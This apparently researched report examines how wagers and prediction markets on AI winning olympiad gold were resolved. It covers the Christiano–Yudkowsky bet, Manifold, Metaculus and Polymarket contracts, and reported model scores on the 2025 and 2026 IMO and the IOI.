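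Epoch AI adds that no public model solved problem 1 on MathArena. Huang and Yang told their model to use induction on that problem, so the hint looks more valuable than they allowed. But their system also corrected its proofs over many rounds, whereas MathArena only picked the best of a batch. The gap between 13 points and 35 could come from the hints, the corrections or both. Running the same procedure without the two added sentences would separate the two effects. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a reply promising that an automatic agent would follow soon.

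### Why the public-access market resolved No

A trader called Lovre had to choose between these two tests. Lovre ran a Manifold market on whether the public could use an AI that had been accessible before the 2025 IMO to produce gold-winning solutions once the problems were online. OpenAI's and Google's experimental systems didn't qualify because the public couldn't use them. On 29 July, Lovre resolved the market, citing MathArena and calling the outcome a clear No.

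Another trader asked whether Huang and Yang's paper counted, and suggested giving people some time to try clever prompts on older models. Lovre objected to the hints and the 20 samples, and said a prompt could make a model solve all six problems by including the solutions and asking the model to repeat them. People who know the solutions can also steer a model towards them in much less obvious ways.

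Lovre also made the Yes bettors an offer. If one prompting strategy got a current model to gold on the 2025 problems, and exactly the same strategy then got that model to gold or near-gold in 2026, Lovre would admit the error and pay them twice what they would have won. This is a good test because nobody can tailor a prompt in 2025 to problems that don't exist yet.

The Yes side had a case under the literal wording of the contract, since two researchers had used a public model to produce what they said were five correct solutions. But Lovre had stated in February, before there was any result to dispute, that the market was meant to minimise the information flowing from the IMO to the AI. Two sentences naming the right method are such information, so No was a reasonable resolution. The complaint about samples was less fair, because MathArena had used 32 samples for every attempt.

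The other Manifold market accepted "equivalent performance" on the problems after their release, so a late test could still count. Its traders argued about whether Huang and Yang's checking procedure was part of the AI. The market required a model published before the contest, and Gemini met that requirement, but the procedure had not been published by then. One trader, who admitted to having a stake in the answer, thought this should disqualify the result. The market gave Yes a 6% chance.

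### The informatics question and its February date

Old exams were treated differently on Metaculus. In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, qumeric (2022) asked when an AI would win gold at the IOI. The question resolved with the date 3 February 2025, although no IOI took place that month.

The explanation is in Manifold's market *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, which copied its outcome from Metaculus. Its rules required the AI to have the same time as the students and no earlier access to the problems. The contest had to be the "most current" one when the AI achieved its score, so the 2024 problems counted until the next IOI. When the market resolved Yes in April, a trader linked to a February OpenAI preprint reporting gold for its o3 model on the 2024 problems. The preprint's month matches Metaculus's date, so the preprint was almost certainly the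 evidence.

OpenAI had also taken part in the 2024 contest when it happened, with a specialised system called o1-ioi. The different scores on that one set of problems show how much depends on the version and the conditions:

| System | Submissions allowed per problem | Score | Gold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-ioi, at the contest | 50 | 213 | No |
| o1-ioi, relaxed rules | 10,000 | 362.14 | Yes |
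| o3, tested afterwards | 50 | 395.64 | Yes |

*OpenAI's o1 Competing on IOI* (El-Kishky, 2024) reports the first score, which put the system in the 49th percentile. *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming* (Saengja) reports the other two. Students can submit up to 50 programs per problem and get limited feedback on each, so 10,000 submissions are a large advantage.

Under Christiano's rule only the first score would count, and OpenAI would have failed. Under the "most current" rule o3's score was good enough, even though OpenAI tested it months after the contest. AdamK had this precedent in mind. Retrospective tests are also easier to accept in programming, because a computer runs each submission and nobody has to judge a proof. OpenAI still had to establish whether o3 had seen the problems.

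The choice of rule made little difference, because a stricter contract would have resolved only a few months later than Metaculus's question did. Later in 2025, an OpenAI system entered the IOI's online track for AI under the same five-hour and 50-submission limits as the students. It earned a gold-level score and ranked behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025).

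### The open-source question

The other Metaculus question, open since March 2021, is when an open-source AI will win IMO gold. Its terms, as *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* quotes them, also require the "most current IMO test" and exclude previous years. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's gold-level system was open-source, so their July 2025 results didn't settle the question. One copy of the Metaculus page shows a median forecast of 12 June 2026, shortly before that year's contest. By October 2025 the estimate had moved to 15 August 2026, shortly after the contest.

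The first serious candidate was DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 27 November 2025. Anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) under a permissive licence, according to Willison's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* (2025). DeepSeek reported that the model achieved a gold-medal score on the 2025 IMO when given extra computing power. The Independent described it as the first open model to do so in *China’s DeepSeek releases first AI capable of top score at maths Olympiad* (2025).

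The 2025 exam was still the most current one, so DeepSeekMath-V2 has a reasonable claim under the quoted terms. It has no claim under the Grand Challenge's rule, which required release before the first day of the exam, because DeepSeek released it four months afterward. Open weights let other people repeat the test, but they don't show whether the model trained on solutions to the six problems, all of which had been public for months by November. DeepSeek also reported the score itself. A strict judge could also object that DeepSeek published the weights but not everything needed to build the model.

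The 2026 contest produced more candidates. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a blog post from a company that makes a coding tool, reported these scores for open-weight models, with a gold cut-off of 29:

| Model | Reported score | Points from complete solutions only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 21 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | 21 |

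These problems were new, so contamination was less of a worry, but the scoring was much looser. Other AI models marked the proofs, and Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem, the kind of selection Tao had warned about. Three of the models were only one point above the cut-off. The last column shows the scores under Christiano's rule against partial credit. None of the four reached gold under that rule, though Kimi K3 missed it by only one point.

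Xiaohongshu says its dots-note-3.0 was officially graded, but the model was not yet open. This could be the strongest claim of all if Metaculus lets a later release count, but a rule requiring release before the exam would exclude it.

The question was still unresolved in November 2025, when qumeric's page listed it with a median of 28 August 2026. There is no sign that Metaculus has since accepted any of these systems.

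## How the wager and the markets were settled

Yudkowsky won the wager on gold. The Manifold market tracking the wager resolved Yes after Christiano confirmed the result, although the evidence for some of the facts he cared about came from the companies' own statements. On Polymarket, people had traded about $1 million on a similar question, and the last buyers of No paid 99.9 cents for a contract worth at most a dollar.

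### Christiano's criteria and the July results

Just before the 2025 exam, Christiano listed on Manifold what he would need to see before conceding. A single qualifying system was enough. This table applies his list to the two companies that announced 35 points that July:

| Criterion | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credible public announcement | Met | Met |
| Enough complete solutions for gold, ignoring partial credit | Met | Met |
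| One final proof per problem | Met on the company's word | Met on the company's word |
| At most 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Met on the company's word | Met on the company's word |
| Software written and computers in place before 15 July | Met, judging by the dates | Met, judging by the dates |
| Attempt within a week of the contest | Met | Met |
| Settings chosen before the exam and not adjusted afterwards | Unknown | Unknown |
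| No picking the best of several full attempts | Unknown | Unknown |

His rule about translation into Lean didn't apply, because both systems worked in ordinary language.

Where facts were unknown, Christiano's rule gave the benefit of the doubt to an attempt made promptly. A stricter judge could reasonably have demanded a log of every run, but neither man had asked for one when they made the bet.

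Christiano also had a rule for doubtful marks. He would imagine that the AI had an effective team leader to argue its case before the Jury, which neither company's system had. If he still couldn't tell whether the proofs deserved gold, and the company had no defensible claim to it, he would settle the bet at his own probability that they deserved gold. At 70%, Yudkowsky would have got most of the credit. Christiano doubted he would need this rule, and he apparently didn't. By the time he confirmed the result, both sets of proofs had been public for months, and nobody had found a serious error in them.

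Christiano's list didn't mention reference material, so whether a model had any didn't matter under his terms. Google gave its model a curated collection of good solutions to earlier problems, according to the company's announcement in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, while OpenAI's Noam Brown said his company's model had not looked anything up during the test. Students can't bring notes into the exam, so a bet that copied all the rules for students might have counted OpenAI's result but not Google's.

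### What the two men said afterwards

The evidence that Christiano conceded is a comment under his 2022 post, where a reader wrote that the market had "resolved to yes, with Paul confirming". The comment doesn't quote him, but the market could resolve Yes only if he or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so confirming the outcome amounted to conceding.

Yudkowsky does not appear to have publicly claimed victory after 19 July 2025. In the spring, a trader on Manifold had asked him how likely he was to rule on the question, especially if a model got gold but its computing time was unclear. Someone who was evidently Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano would probably work out how their debate had settled and "hopefully write that up" in enough detail for the market to use. They don't seem to have published such a write-up, but the market didn't need one because either man's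 word was enough.

Readers had been less sure on the day OpenAI announced its result. One thought it didn't yet count by the standards of the bet but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it met Yudkowsky's looser condition, that the technical capability exist by the end of 2025. The July systems also met Christiano's stricter condition, that the AI be built before the contest, so Yudkowsky earned the full bit of credit Christiano had promised for a gold.

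Christiano was not the only one to underestimate AI. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), where he announced that his own team had reached gold, Alexander Wei recalled that his doctoral adviser had him forecast in 2021, the year of the wager, how AI would do at mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a set of competition problems much easier than the olympiad's, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Forecasters generally made the same error, according to median forecasts quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. In July 2021 they expected an AI gold in 2043, in July 2022 they expected it in 2029, and in July 2024 they expected it in 2026.

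### The hardest problem

Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. No AI did. Under his rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was problem 6, because it was combinatorics, and neither OpenAI nor Google solved it. In 2024 it was problem 3, which Google DeepMind's systems did not solve.

He gained no credit from this, because Yudkowsky had made no forecast about it. Even if Yudkowsky had said 16% here too, Christiano would have earned only

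log₂ (0.96 / 0.84) ≈ 0.19 bits,

much less than the bit he lost on gold.

In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Mowshowitz thought the outcome of the wager was "not super clear cut" because, in his view, Christiano had largely been doubting that an AI could solve the hardest problem, and was right about that. That fairly describes Christiano's thinking, but the bet itself was clear enough. Christiano had forecast gold and the hardest problem separately precisely because an AI might get gold without solving that problem, and he gave gold an 8% chance.

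In his July comment, he said his main worry had been that a fairly traditional theorem prover would get gold in a year when 28 points were enough. He had thought an AI had a better chance at problems 1 and 4, geometry, inequalities in three variables and certain kinds of equations, and that solving all of these would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. He had thought it very unlikely that a large language model could solve hard, one-off combinatorics problems.

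Language models writing prose won gold in 2025, when the cut-off was 35 points. Christiano had expected a different kind of system and a lower cut-off. But the one problem the models failed to solve was a hard, one-off combinatorics problem, so he predicted which problems would be hard for machines much better than how soon they would solve the rest.

If the two perfect scores claimed in 2026 are valid, AI systems also solved that year's hardest problem, but his 4% forecast only covered contests through 2025.

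### How easy the other five were

Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that the golds revealed little about progress, because five of the problems were easy enough for earlier systems to solve and the sixth was far too hard for them. It based this on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. Higher numbers on his scale mean harder problems, and he calls a problem rated 50 "brutal".

| Problem | Field | Rating | Epoch AI's view of the problem |
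| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight is enough |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Long, and needs creativity and abstraction |

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems in that period were rated 50.

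AI systems had already solved harder problems than the five. In May 2025, Google announced that an earlier version of its model had solved a problem rated 30 on the USAMO, the American national olympiad. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. No problem at the 2025 IMO was rated between 25 and 50, so the 2025 golds couldn't show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

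Chen rated problem 3 the hardest of the five, and it illustrates what Epoch AI meant by the obvious approach. It concerns functions *f* from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers, where *f*(*a*) must divide *b*ᵃ − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*) for every *a* and *b*. The natural first step is to try simple values, and setting both *a* and *b* equal to *n* shows that *f*(*n*) divides *n*ⁿ. Trying prime numbers next gives most of the rest of the solution, and both companies' models took roughly this route. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, pointed out that over 15% of contestants solved the problem, more than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years.

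Problem 1 was harder for the models than it is for people. A person can see that removing one side of the sunny-lines triangle leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, and Chen's solution explains this in one sentence. OpenAI's and Google's models each needed paragraphs of algebra to prove it. Epoch AI suspected that the models lacked spatial intuition and used their extra thinking time to compensate.

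Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. A 4 × 4 grid shows why the first idea fails. Below, each letter is a tile and each dot is an uncovered square:

```
Gaps on the diagonal     A better arrangement

     . A A A                  A . B B
     B . C C                  A C C .
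     D D . E                  . C C D
     F F F .                  E E . D

     6 tiles                  5 tiles
```

Putting the gaps on the diagonal takes 4,048 tiles on the full grid. A more elaborate version of the second arrangement needs only 2,112. A contestant has to find the pattern and then prove that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles, which is the difficult part. Epoch AI inferred from the scores that no language model had even found the right number.

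Epoch AI saw a real advance in reliability. Each winning model produced five proofs in a row without a logical gap, even though it could submit only one proof per problem and wrote in a form that no computer could check. Earlier models could sometimes solve similar problems but were much less reliable.

The 2025 problems both helped and hurt Yudkowsky's side of the wager. A system that can solve easy and medium problems but no hard ones would usually solve four and score 28 points, which is often below the gold cut-off. In 2025 there were five such problems. But students also found them easier, which raised the cut-off to 35 and left the AI systems no room for a mistake on those five. Christiano had already allowed for a lucky year when he raised his forecast to 8%, so his forecast should not be judged more leniently because one occurred.

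### The price of the wager's market

The market on the wager swung a long way before it resolved:

| Date | Price of Yes |
| --- | --- |
| Early 2022 | One trader bets it down from 58% to 40% |
| July 2024, around the silver-level result | Jumps of 20 and 30 percentage points |
| Early 2025 | 85% |
| Spring 2025 | 82% |
| 12 July 2025 | 45% |
| After OpenAI's announcement on 19 July | 93% |
| Final outcome | Resolved Yes |

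The trader who pushed the price down in 2022 thought No was a bargain at 58%, but complained that the bet would tie up play money for years. Anyone who wanted to correct a wrong price would have had to tie up play money too, so the early prices are weak evidence of what people believed. Manifold considered lending traders part of their stakes to address this. By early 2025 it was offering loans again, and one trader celebrated by offering to buy 10,000 worth of Yes at 70%.

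The fall from 82% to 45% is more puzzling, because it happened while AI systems were improving. Traders had some discouraging evidence. In the spring, one pointed out on Manifold that leading language models had scored under 5% on the USAMO. Another replied that the market covered any kind of AI. However, AlphaProof had taken up to three days on a problem and had failed at combinatorics. Within weeks, Gemini 2.5 scored about 25% on the same exam, but a sceptic on Manifold found that score suspicious because the problems were public by then.

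Traders also worried that the organisers would choose problems to thwart AI. One suggested that machines might do badly on contrived games in which Alice has to beat Bob. Problem 5 on the 2025 paper was a game between Alice and Bazza, but the models solved it with little trouble, perhaps because it reduced to algebra.

Some of the discount reflected doubt about how the judges would rule. Pietrokc had declined to bet because he didn't trust the resolution, which he expected to be messy in December. By then, he thought, models would have trained on the 2025 problems, and a company might claim to have filtered them out. It also bothered him that a Yes from either judge was enough, since this gave Yes two chances to win. Another trader asked how the market would resolve if Christiano or Yudkowsky said that the laboratories probably had a gold-level system, but that the systems they had shown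 might have been contaminated.

The rise from 45% to 93% took the odds from about 0.8 to 1 to about 13 to 1. This means traders treated the week's news, mostly OpenAI's announcement, as about 16 times likelier if the market resolved Yes than if it resolved No. The IMO had not yet confirmed any AI's score. Anyone who bought Yes at 45% and held it more than doubled their stake. Mikhail Samin, who had bet on an AI gold since 2023, said that the IMO markets had been "incredibly underpriced", especially over the previous year. That is easier to say afterwards, but 45% does look low given that several companies were entering and one of them had missed gold by a point the year before.

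### The "N/A" of 9 December

The label "resolved Dec 9, N/A" on several copies of the market's page refers to the sweepstakes version, in which people traded for cash prizes, and not to the whole question. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, a single question could have both a play-money market and a sweepstakes market. The question's creator normally resolved the play-money market, but only Manifold's staff could resolve the sweepstakes market.

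The label appears below a banner for Manifold's sweepstakes. It also appears on copies whose newest comments date from April and May 2025, so the date must be 9 December 2024, seven months before the exam. That fits what a trader was told at the time, that the criteria weren't good enough for a sweepstakes. The play-money market stayed open and later resolved Yes.

According to Manifold's checklist, a sweepstakes question should have unambiguous criteria and preferably resolve soon. This question depended on how two men would interpret a conversation from 2021, so it was a poor candidate and cancelling it was sensible.

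### Jack's market and a looser one

Pietrokc preferred a market on the 2025 contest run by a trader called Jack. Its price was 77% in the spring and 52% in a later copy on Manifold, so traders lost confidence there too, despite the better terms. The market defined gold as a score good enough for a medal, described as roughly the top 50 human contestants. The AI systems scored 35 points, which tied them with 46 students and put them behind only 26, so they met that description too.

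Traders on Jack's market had argued about how many tries an AI should get. Pietrokc hoped for one submission per problem, as students have. Another trader answered that a system working in Lean could try a billion times, because the computer would reject the failed proofs, but that nobody would read ten prose solutions to find a good one. The 2025 results fitted the prediction about prose fairly well, since OpenAI and Google each submitted one prose proof per problem, however many drafts their models had written.

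OpenAI and Google announced their results a month before Jack's deadline of 20 August, and both companies said they had kept to the time limit. The market should therefore have resolved Yes, though its final resolution is unconfirmed. The only evidence Jack's rules required was a report in reliable publications, though a suspicious trader could still have asked for proof that the models had worked without the internet.

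A smaller market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, had much less careful terms. Under them, an AI "must win Gold in that particular Olympiad Competition" before the end of 2025. Read literally, this was impossible, because only students can win medals. The market's creator still resolved the mathematics option Yes within days of the announcements. Only 16 people had traded on it. In the visible comments, people argue about whether an AI could do the laboratory work at the physics and chemistry olympiads, but nobody objects to the mathematics result.

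### Polymarket's two contracts

Polymarket's 2025 contract used nearly the same words. It would resolve Yes if "any AI gets a gold medal" at the IMO by 31 December. Accrue's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?* puts the total traded at $1.0 million, and Struct counts 929 traders and 7,740 transactions.

The important difference was Polymarket's resolution source. Its contract would resolve Yes if either the inactive IMO Grand Challenge or the separate AIMO prize showed that an AI had won "the challenge/prize". Neither appears to have declared OpenAI or Google a winner.

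A holder of Yes could have argued that the opening sentence described the event and that the sources were meant only to confirm it. The IMO's president had said that Google earned a gold-medal score, which is better confirmation than either named source could give. But a holder of No could fairly have replied that no AI had received a medal and no named source had announced a winner. The creator of the smaller market on Manifold could ignore the literal meaning of "win Gold", but the written terms here gave traders little reason to expect the same leniency.

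By the end, almost no one expected Yes to win. In the last trades that Struct lists, one buyer repeatedly paid $99.90 for 100 No shares, for a profit of 10 cents if No won. Buyers of Yes were paying a tenth of a cent per share, mostly a few cents in total, at odds of a thousand to one. The contract almost certainly resolved No, though Struct shows no final ruling. There is no sign of a formal dispute over the outcome.

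The price was a good forecast of how Polymarket would settle the contract, but someone who looked it up in December 2025 without reading the terms would have wrongly concluded that AI had failed at the olympiad.

Some traders seem not to have learned this from the 2025 contract. On 12 November 2025, Polymarket opened a contract for 2026 with the same wording and two sources. In spring 2026, Yes shares mostly traded at 60 to 82 cents, according to Struct. In one of the larger trades, one buyer paid about $170 for 221 Yes shares and another paid about $51 for the No side, and the winner would collect $221.

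Two companies then claimed perfect scores, with evidence of official marking for at least one of them. This should have raised the price of Yes, but the price fell. A copy of Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* from August shows it at 15%. Traders had probably been betting on what AI could do, and looked at the resolution sources only when a perfect score failed to settle the contract.

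People had traded only about $10,000 on this contract, so a few small orders could move the price a long way. The same copy also gives a figure of 22%. The contract runs until 31 December 2026 and could still resolve Yes if one of its two sources recognised an AI as the winner, or if Polymarket read the terms more generously than the traders expect.

Real-money and play-money prices had already diverged before the 2025 exam. A trader on Jack's market noticed that real-money markets were at about 30% while Manifold was at about 70%, and another guessed that the real-money markets concerned an open-source AI. That was probably wrong for Polymarket, which had no open-source condition, but the trader was right to look for a difference in the markets' terms. Anyone who assumed the two markets had to resolve the same way, and bought Yes where it was cheaper and No on the other site, could have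 lost both bets.

### The $500 bet with Michael Vassar

A private wager had simpler terms. Michael Vassar, a former president of the organisation that became Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bet $500 against an AI winning IMO gold by 2026. His opponent took most of the terms from Metaculus's question. The AI had to earn the equivalent of a gold medal on the most recent IMO, but it didn't have to be open-source. Mowshowitz agreed to settle any disagreement between the two.

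Vassar's opponent had also said that if he lost because AI failed at the IMO, he would conclude that the models still lacked a good way to search for solutions, since he thought they already had good intuitions. After the silver-level result in 2024, he wrote that he would very likely win.

The July 2025 results appear to meet his terms. They came from the current exam, reached the equivalent of gold and arrived in time, and the companies' refusal to release their models didn't matter. Mowshowitz needed to publish a ruling only if the two men disagreed, and there is no public record that they did, or that Vassar paid. If they had asked him, he would probably have accepted the results as gold, because he described both companies' results as gold-medal performances the day after Google's announcement.

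Naming a person as the arbiter worked well for the wager because both bettors knew him and the stakes were small. Polymarket's traders were strangers with far more money at stake, so they had good reason to want a source that none of them could influence. But Polymarket chose sources whose job did not include answering the question.

### The outcomes side by side

| Bet or contract | Deciding clause | Outcome |
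| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky on gold | An AI built before the contest gets gold within the time limit | Happened in 2025; one bit of credit to Yudkowsky |
| Christiano on the hardest problem | An AI solves the problem his rule selects, by 2025 | Did not happen |
| Manifold, the wager | Either man acknowledges success | Yes, with Christiano's confirmation |
| Manifold, sweepstakes version | Same question, resolved by Manifold's staff | N/A, evidently in December 2024 |
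| Manifold, Jack's market | Gold-level score in the students' time, reported by 20 August 2025 | Terms apparently met; final resolution unconfirmed |
| Manifold, several olympiads | An AI "must win Gold", as judged by the creator | Yes for the IMO |
| Manifold, public access | The public could use the AI before the contest | No |
| Polymarket 2025 | The Grand Challenge or AIMO prize shows that an AI has won | Almost certainly No; last trades at 99.9 cents |
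| Polymarket 2026 | Same two sources | Open until 31 December; Yes at 15% in August |
| Vassar's $500 bet | Gold-equivalent score on the current IMO, with Mowshowitz as arbiter | Terms apparently met; no public record of payment |
| Metaculus, open-source AI | The winning AI must be open-source | No sign of a resolution |
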